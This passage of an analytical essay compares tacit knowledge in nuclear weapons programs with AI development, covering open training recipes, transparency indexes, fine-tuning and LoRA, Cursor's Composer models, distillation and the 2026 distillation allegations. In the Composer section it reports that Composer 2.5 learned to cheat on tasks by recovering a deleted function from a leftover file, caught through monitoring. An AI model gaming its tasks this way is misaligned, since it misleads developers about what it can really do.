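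This is good evidence about advanced weapons, in which small changes can have large effects, but weaker evidence about a first, crude bomb. The people who gave it also had a professional interest in the value of their own judgement, although they described failed predictions, which suggests they weren't simply flattering themselves.

Livermore's early history provides some independent evidence. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed badly. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, but he says the designers were also deliberately trying designs, materials and techniques unlike those of Los Alamos. They might have done better if they had copied an existing weapon.

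### Copying the first bomb

The Soviet Union tried to copy an American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and that Stalin gave the work top priority. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

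The Soviet Union, devastated by war, had to build a plutonium industry as well as design a bomb, and that industry would have taken years to build however complete the stolen description was. So the length of the program doesn't show that the description was of little use. Nobody knows how long the Soviet designers would have taken without Fuchs.

Britain is a better case, because several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb and its program too began by trying to copy that design. American law cut off cooperation in 1946. The British work took longer than the Manhattan Project, ran into many practical problems and ended in a significantly different design. Britain also had to produce its own fissile material, so again the delay can't be attributed to missing skill alone. The practical problems and design changes are better evidence, since they show that British engineers had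 to solve for themselves many problems that the Americans had already solved.

Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. If the reports are right, this is the most direct evidence that explicit knowledge was not enough, although Pakistan would still have had to enrich its own uranium to build an arsenal.

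MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Textbook physics would survive, but building the weapons again would be partly "reinvention rather than simply copying". The idea persists in Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), which treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

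Their findings do not, however, rule out that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude weapon fairly quickly, and they say South Africa did this to some extent. South Africa's program was also the fastest of the later ones. A state that wants only a few simple weapons may therefore need much less of this experience than the American laboratories did.

### Do the two findings conflict?

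The two findings mostly don't conflict, because they concern different achievements. Livermore showed that a few able people could produce a plausible design on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi showed that turning designs into dependable weapons took a large organization whose members had learned much of their work by doing it. Frank held both views. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder and at least as important.

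The experiment supports MacKenzie and Spinardi in one respect. Dobson and Selden found no finished design in the library and spent more than two years developing their own understanding. They recognized how far it had moved beyond their first complete design only while writing their final report. They had to learn as designers elsewhere had, although the published physics gave them a better start.

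Dobson and Selden believed that their design was credible without a test, whereas professional designers relied on past tests to correct their calculations. Eby and Germain's criticism favours the professionals, but so much of the record is still secret that nobody outside government can say how far wrong Dobson and Selden were. Even a perfectly reliable design would have made little difference to a state like Iraq or Libya, because Iraq still needed to enrich uranium and Libya had left equipment in its crates.

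### When publication helps

A program that needs several things has to wait for the last of them. Suppose a country would need three years to design a bomb and ten to produce the plutonium, and can do both at once. Receiving a complete design on the first day would still leave it ten years from a bomb. The design would matter if the country could buy or steal the plutonium, because the country would then be waiting for the design. Governments therefore have good reason to keep designs secret, even though the National Security Archive, like most who study the subject, regards fissile material as the greater barrier.

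Published knowledge can also help before the technical work begins. Burr (2003), *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that the "big secret" was that the bomb had gone off. But everyone working on later programs already knew this, so it cannot explain why some programs succeeded and others failed.

Other technologies have been held back by a lack of skill. During the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. Dennis writes that other laboratories often could not build one without somebody who had worked with Lawrence. Hiring one Berkeley graduate could solve a problem that another paper would have done little to fix. Manufacturers have since built much of that skill into machines that a company can buy, as they have with PCR.

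Public knowledge makes a technology easier to build only as far as lack of knowledge was the obstacle. It could help more in AI than it did with the bomb. A weapon drawing is useless without a factory, but anyone with suitable chips can run published training code, which gives them part of the means of production as well as the design. How large a part depends on whether developers publish the whole training recipe or only an outline.

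## How much of what AI developers know is published?

Apart from the chips, everything needed to train a good language model is publicly available, including the data. The companies with the strongest models publish far less about those models, and they are most secretive about the data.

### Olmo 3, a fully open model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, released the Olmo 3 language models in late 2025. The largest has 32 billion parameters, or weights. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2 released the weights along with the training data, the software for preparing the data and for training and testing the models, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and logs of the training runs. For pretraining alone, Ai2 published 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned text.

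The paper lists more than 60 authors, about 30 of them as core contributors. Most are affiliated with Ai2, some jointly with a university.

Training and testing the largest model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining and the other nine for post-training. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research behind the recipe, which the team had developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Even so, a newcomer to AI can download a complete, working recipe, whereas the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found no finished design in their library.

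Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 only with other open models, so their results don't show how far it was behind the closed frontier models of late 2025. The closest comparison is with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version of Olmo that Ai2 trained for three more weeks scored higher on a mathematics competition (78 against 71) and lower on graduate-level science questions (58 against 67). Ai2 achieved these similar results with about a sixth as much training text, which suggests that Alibaba's unpublished methods give it no great advantage at this size. But Qwen 3 32B was not a frontier model, and the Qwen 3 family includes a model about seven times as large.

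### Open weights without the data

Most developers of open-weight models publish less than Ai2. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies, release their weights with a technical report. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a free guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and makes tools for training them, collects the settings from several such reports. For DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, it gives the architecture, number of parameters, amount of training text and learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

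Both models are much larger than Olmo 3. They have 671 billion and about a trillion parameters, although each uses fewer than 40 billion for any one token. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the amount of training text gives a rough measure of pretraining compute. By that measure, each took about three times as much as Olmo 3.

DeepSeek says how much text it trained on but little about what that text contained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on five questions about the properties of their training data, and DeepSeek earned a point only for disclosing its size. It did not adequately disclose which languages or subjects the data covered, give outsiders access to the data, or describe it well enough for them to recreate it.

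This omission is serious because Hugging Face considers choosing and preparing data by far the most influential part of training a language model. It can also be the most expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on one small model, including $4 million on processing data and $2 million on the final pretraining run.

Still, a report that omits the training data can help a capable rival. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's published architecture and assembled its own data. A less capable developer would have to rely on public datasets such as Ai2's.

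### What the closed developers withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about their most important model. The latest edition, from 2025, covers 13 companies and the models they offered around May of that year. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about this drop because the criteria changed. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and nine stayed the same.

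Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes 34 questions about the data, compute, methods and other resources that went into a model. IBM earned all 34 points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Publishing weights does not guarantee a good score on the full index. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights but scored 32 and 26, although open-weight developers did better on average than closed ones.

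| Stage | What a newcomer can get | What leading closed developers mostly withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designs and weights of many open models | Size and structure of their best models |
| Data | Trillions of tokens of cleaned text, and the software for cleaning it | Sources, amounts, languages and subjects |
| Optimization | Learning rates and other settings | The same settings for their own models |
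| Training infrastructure | Free training software and guides | Number of chips, length of runs, their own software |
| Post-training | Example data, code and results for each step | The examples, and the abilities they trained for |
| Evaluation | Standard tests and software to run them | Code and prompts behind their scores |

OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture. But OpenAI and Google release open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, whose architecture anyone can examine. Secrecy about architecture is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, especially since Hugging Face finds that recent open models all refine the same 2017 design, the transformer.

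OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI earned no points for disclosing the properties of their data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing data. New laws have changed little so far. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI that March. They found five summaries, mostly from open developers, and four of these met the standard.

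A California law in force since January 2026 requires only a "high-level summary" of training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that many companies treat how they select and clean data as a trade secret. Even a full list of sources would not give a newcomer the whole method. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws do not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset.

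For optimization, Hugging Face's table of published settings includes no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Free software covers much of the training infrastructure. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Megatron-LM, which anyone can download, though Hugging Face warns that beginners find it hard to modify. Hugging Face has also written a free manual on spreading training across many chips, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The largest pretraining runs use far more chips, and much less has been published about work on that scale. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points on compute. Developers also rarely share their training code, according to Stanford's annual survey of AI, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

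Ai2 published the example data and code it used for post-training, along with the results of each step. Judging by Wan and colleagues' scores, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not adequately disclose even which abilities they were trying to improve in post-training.

Developers appear more open about evaluation, because test results are good advertising. Twelve of the 13 companies published results, but only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A newcomer can therefore measure its own model well but can't be sure what a rival's score means.

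The index also covers whether each company discloses how it organizes the staff who build and release its model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, did. None of the three is a leading developer, so a newcomer can learn much more about how a frontier model works than about how its developer organizes its staff.

### Mistakes that papers leave out

Papers mostly report what worked. *The Smol Training Playbook* also describes what went wrong when Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 H100 chips for about a month. The team had already trained several models and tested its choices in more than 100 small experiments.

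Training slowed sharply within hours of starting. The team found that its shared storage system was running out of room and kept moving parts of the dataset elsewhere. Engineers copied the data to each machine and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy, but the slowdowns continued. The team eventually traced them to the software that feeds data to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the earlier experiments had been too short to reveal the fault.

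The engineers switched to older software, and the model's errors began to fluctuate more. Somebody recognized the pattern from a bug several years earlier, when the software had not shuffled the data thoroughly. The engineers shuffled the data again and restarted.

Two days later, after a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same point. Its training errors were falling normally, so the team noticed the problem only because it had kept checkpoints of the earlier model. The software had set the starting weights incorrectly when it split the model between chips. The engineers had already tested almost everything else, so they found the mistake within a day, then restarted the run from the beginning.

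The fix took only a few lines of code, but finding it depended on good records, careful testing and a willingness to abandon two days of work on hundreds of chips. In Iraq's nuclear program, scientists hid a missed deadline until they could blame somebody else. A team that hid problems that way might have let the run finish. Hugging Face estimated that the resulting model would have been about as good as its predecessor at almost twice the cost.

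The experiments and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A developer that copied the final recipe exactly could skip much of that work, but one that changed it would have to repeat some of the experiments. Published advice does not always work for a new model. An earlier paper had recommended making a quarter of the training data computer code, but this made Hugging Face's model worse on English tests, and the team settled on a tenth.

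Ai2 also needed trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to predict the best settings for a given model, so they ran each step several times. They also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable systems.

In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall claims that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper. He helped write the playbook, so his claim isn't independent support for it. The playbook's story is more persuasive than his general claim because it describes specific faults and how the engineers found them. But it can't show how often such faults ruin a project, since teams that fail rarely publish a guide.

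### Does unpublished know-how stay secret?

In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Jordan Schneider asks what a government would gain by stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and reading the company's emails for a few months. His guest Shawn Wang, an engineer, thinks the thief would still lack important skills, because running a very large group of chips takes hard-won expertise, some of it specific to one company's equipment. Another guest, the investor Alessio Fanelli, compares the thief to the Soviet chip industry, which could copy a product but not the process behind it, and so soon fell behind again.

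Wang also thinks that valuable ideas leak. Researchers at rival companies studied or worked together, and they talk at parties in San Francisco. They also change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and California does not let employers enforce noncompete agreements. For example, some of the team at the French company Mistral had worked on Meta's Llama models, and Mistral then built a model that Fanelli considers better for its size.

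The two views are compatible if ideas spread through conversation and skills spread through hiring. Anthropic's history fits this. Its founders came from OpenAI, and Fanelli noted that they had still not matched GPT-4. By 2025, Wan and colleagues included Anthropic in their index because it was at the technical frontier. Experienced people had evidently brought much of the knowledge they needed or relearned it, though this is weak evidence of how a group without that experience would have fared.

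These are well-connected outsiders' opinions from 2024, and Fanelli admitted that OpenAI's secrecy made it hard to judge. They show that knowledge leaks, but not how quickly.

Know-how also spreads through software, which neither guest discussed. Once Hugging Face had corrected the fault in its free training framework, later users could get the correction without understanding it. By contrast, Iranian technicians had to learn not to touch centrifuge parts with bare hands, as would every new technician. Shared software can also spread mistakes, such as the fault this framework originally contained. Still, Kimi K2 is good evidence that such software now contains a lot of know-how. Wang had expected the expertise behind trillion-parameter models to remain "very proprietary", but Moonshot trained this one with a public framework and an architecture based on DeepSeek's.

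Software and guides don't contain some of the skill that engineers have, particularly the judgement needed to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before. A badly run developer can download the same software and guides as everybody else, but it will find it harder to hire and keep engineers with that skill. Yugoslavia's nuclear program lost its scientists to jobs abroad, and an AI developer that treats its engineers badly may likewise lose know-how to competitors faster than it gains it from them.

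## What can a group gain by fine-tuning a model it could not have built?

An organization that can't hire or keep good AI engineers can still download a model that such engineers built. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

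Nuclear weapons have no close counterpart to a downloadable model. Libya bought parts for an enrichment plant, but it still needed a capable organization to assemble and run it. If China did give Pakistan enough uranium for two bombs, Pakistan would still have needed more uranium for a third. Published weights are the finished product, and whoever downloads them can copy them for every office at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download.

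### What the user still has to supply

A downloaded model can handle many general tasks immediately, but organizations fine-tune one when they need something more specific. Suppose a tax office wants a model to draft replies to taxpayers' letters in the office's own style. The office needs chips, a few engineers who know the standard software, and a few thousand letters with good replies. Experienced staff have to choose or write those replies, although a stronger model could produce some of them.

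The office also has to find out whether the fine-tuning worked. It should compare the altered model with the original on letters that neither has seen, and somebody must be willing to tell the director if the new one is no better. Public test scores won't settle this. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, found that such scores were only loosely related to a model's usefulness to programmers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built its own test from its engineers' daily work. Its typical task required changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two standard public tests.

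### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

In full fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model and let every weight change. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the largest Olmo 3, therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, which is less than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100 chips.

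Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the engineers choose a rank of 16. B then has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the software can add the two.

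W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. B and A contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, about 0.8 percent as many as W. Engineers usually fill B with zeros at the start, so the model behaves as it did before. Training then changes only B and A.

This saves a lot of memory, because the fixed weights need only about two bytes each. The 32-billion-parameter model would take about 64 gigabytes, plus about 4 for training the additions and some working space. But every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so training can change the matrix in only 16 independent ways. That is often enough to teach a model a format, a tone or a narrow task, but less suitable for teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

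A modest run is cheap. Using eight H100s for a day costs $384 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate Ai2 used to price Olmo 3. A day should be ample time to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 50,000 short examples. Ten attempts at twice that rate would still cost less than $8,000, and the tax office would probably spend more than that on staff time to prepare the examples.

### Cursor's Composer models

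Cursor's Composer 2, a programming model, shows how far a strong company can get with another company's weights. Cursor compared several open models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. It trained the model further on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor trained all the weights rather than using LoRA.

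Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2.5 dates from February 2026. Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, so adapting the model apparently took a couple of months at most. The Composer 2 technical report lists 54 contributors, who had a head start because Cursor had trained two earlier Composer models. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights.

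| Test (percent solved) | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repairs) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

Cursor published all these scores. It tested Kimi K2.5 and its own models, and took the figures for Opus and GPT from their developers. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would mean Composer 2 barely improved on its base there. Outside evidence is more favourable to the later Composer 2.5, which Artificial Analysis ranked third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

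The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model, so Cursor must have used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 percent, or nearly six times Moonshot's.

The work also required considerable skill. Cursor's engineers spread the training across data centres in three regions and built a system that could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers for programming. They found that a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made the training fail after about a hundred steps. When the model started writing long trains of thought into its code comments, they adjusted the rewards. Composer 2.5 also learned to cheat on some tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*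 describes one case in which the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover file. Staff caught the cheating because they monitored how the model solved its tasks. A team that looked only at the rising scores could have missed it.

Cursor skipped the original pretraining, but it still needed a large and competent organization. It also reportedly had more than $2 billion in annual revenue. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a badly run developer could do with the same weights.

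Government-backed projects have also built on other developers' weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded Japanese model, is based on DeepSeek-V3, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The article gives no test scores, so these cases are evidence that the practice is common but not that it works well.

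Outsiders discovered Rakuten's base model by inspecting its configuration files. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and acknowledged the base only after users identified it. A good model is therefore weak evidence that its owner can pretrain one. Hymans thought Washington had overrated North Korea's nuclear program, and a government could make a similar mistake about a rival that had fine-tuned someone else's model.

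### What fine-tuning can and cannot add

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. Sceptics argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers can test this by letting the model attempt each problem several times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the sceptics are right, training should raise the average score but leave this best-of-several score about the same.

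Both scores rose when Cursor trained Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. That inference is reasonable, but in a test that allows only a few attempts, a solution the model would originally have found once in ten thousand attempts would also look new.

A model's earlier training still affects the result of fine-tuning. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning performed better after it. An organization that can afford only a short fine-tuning run therefore depends heavily on the training its supplier has already done.

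Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 with the same base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Cursor had not yet reached that model's limit. But Composer 2.5 was still 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, even though Cursor had specialized entirely in coding. By June 2026 the company was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX, its new owner. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, this model used ten to twenty times as much compute as earlier Cursor models. Once Cursor had access to enough chips, it evidently expected more from building its own base model than from further work on Kimi K2.5.

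### The cost of running a very large model

Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. This reduces computation, but the machines must still hold all the parameters in memory because the next token may need different ones. At one byte each, the parameters take up 1,040 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 chips, which in practice means using two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, running both servers all year would cost about $280,000. Kimi K3 would need at least 35 chips. Engineers can halve the memory needed by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy.

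Serving a model to many people takes far more chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

A small organization can pay another company to run the model. Alibaba charged overseas users $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). At those prices, the tax office could answer 100,000 letters for about $400 if each letter and each reply came to 500 tokens. But the company running the model can raise its prices or cut off the service. To keep control, the office can run a smaller model itself, since one with 32 billion parameters fits on a single H100.

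### Will developers keep releasing weights?

Weights that an organization has already downloaded keep working whatever their developer does next. But the developer can withhold its next model, and the old one loses value as competitors adopt better models.

This dependence is concentrated in China. In September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

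A developer may stop releasing weights because open models bring it attention but not the money to pay for its chips. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives this as the reason Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, kept some new models closed in the spring of 2026. Alibaba's policy has been hard to predict since then. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its best model at the time. But by November it had unveiled its latest flagship without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Outside China, Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later seemed to back away from them, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes.

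Governments may also intervene. In October 2026 China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures. Kimi K3 is large enough to be covered, but the draft exempts weights that are already public. It also leaves room for automatic licences for open-source technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The effect would therefore depend largely on how officials applied the rules.

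Developers also have safety reasons for holding back. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes conditions that DeepSeek published in December. DeepSeek will assess each model separately for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. It can release a model that is weaker in these areas than the strongest existing open model, but a more dangerous one needs further analysis and approval. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. Suppliers may therefore keep publishing strong general models while withholding the abilities a hostile state would most want. But Klyman and Piliero warn that developers' safeguards may stop working once someone else alters a model.

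### Which capabilities need no development capacity?

An organization needs no development capacity for tasks that a published model already does well. It can run the model unaltered to translate and summarize documents, answer questions about them and write ordinary software. Kimi K3's ranking suggests that in mid-2026 published models could do much of what the best models could.

Some harmful uses of a model also don't require an organization that could have trained it. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers using DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. The hackers still needed skills of their own.

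Narrow fine-tuning takes some organizational capacity, since somebody has to choose good examples and test the result honestly. A badly run office could easily fail at this. It would lose a few thousand dollars and some staff time but still have the original model, whereas Iraq had no usable weapon after ten years of work.

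## How far can a stronger model's outputs replace the capacity to build one?

The tax office could have a stronger model write some of its training examples. AI developers use this technique, called distillation, on a far larger scale, and the American government accuses several Chinese companies of depending on it. If the accusation is right, a developer could question a frontier company's model and acquire much of what the company has learned, without hiring its engineers or repeating its experiments.

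In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three companies of misusing distillation, but also says that frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

Engineers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model being trained the "student". Before generating each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Epoch AI notes that distillation, in the strict sense, means training the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities.

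Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, and q(v) the student's. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the next word should name Australia's capital. The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.50) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.40) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.10), or about 0.37. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

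The other method is to train the student on text that the teacher has written. If the teacher wrote token y, the loss is

L = −log q(y)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for Canberra. The student would need many written answers to learn that the teacher gave Sydney four times the probability of Melbourne. With enough answers, both methods train the student toward the same probabilities, because the average loss on the text equals the first loss plus a constant that depends only on the teacher.

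Training a model to match another model's probabilities requires access to them. A company can get the probabilities of its own models, and anyone can compute those of an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return text, so outsiders have to train on written answers. The most useful text is the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its model Claude return a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, to make copying less useful.

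### What passes from teacher to student

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1, its own model trained to reason at length. This distillation is well documented, and Epoch AI compiled the scores.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
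| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller ones lost more, especially in science. Each GPQA question offers four answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The largest student kept about 80 percent of R1's advantage over guessing, the 7-billion-parameter student about half, and the smallest about a fifth. But the smallest solved most of the MATH problems. A small model can probably learn how to work through a problem more easily than it can store many scientific facts. That would fit Epoch AI's observation that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling knowledge.

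Epoch AI describes this as true probability matching. But it also cites DeepSeek's paper as using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, which sounds like training on text. R1 and Qwen also split text into tokens differently, which would make matching probabilities awkward. If DeepSeek did train on text, these scores are a fair guide to what an outsider could achieve, at least when the teacher model's full reasoning is visible.

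The examples come to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $24,000 at the $6 per million that Alibaba charged for text from Qwen3.8-Max. The teacher model's developer has already paid for the research that made its text useful for training other models.

### How much compute does it save?

Distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute for the Qwen students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests, so it also looked for models that kept most of their teacher's ability across many subjects.

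Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is limited. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as much text as comparable models, but distillation was only one part of its method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, judging by their speed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though some tests show a much wider gap. From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute needs several-fold, and by more for a developer that cares about only a few narrow skills.

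If a leader has G times as much compute as a follower, and distillation makes the follower's compute s times as effective, the remaining gap is G/s. If s is 3, a tenfold gap shrinks to about 3.3. If s is 5, it shrinks to 2, and s would have to be 10 to close it. Epoch AI doubts that distillation achieves this across a broad range of abilities.

Even the threefold figure assumes that only the follower benefits. If the leader doubled the value of its own compute by distilling its own models, the gap would be 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7. The saving also applies to producing a given model, while Epoch AI's tenfold gap covers everything a company does with its chips. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

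Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, in which case scores like those of the Qwen students would overstate their general ability.

### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures.

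| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period | Reported aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Better training data, grading of answers |
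| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Reasoning, data cleaning, cyber skills |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Reasoning |

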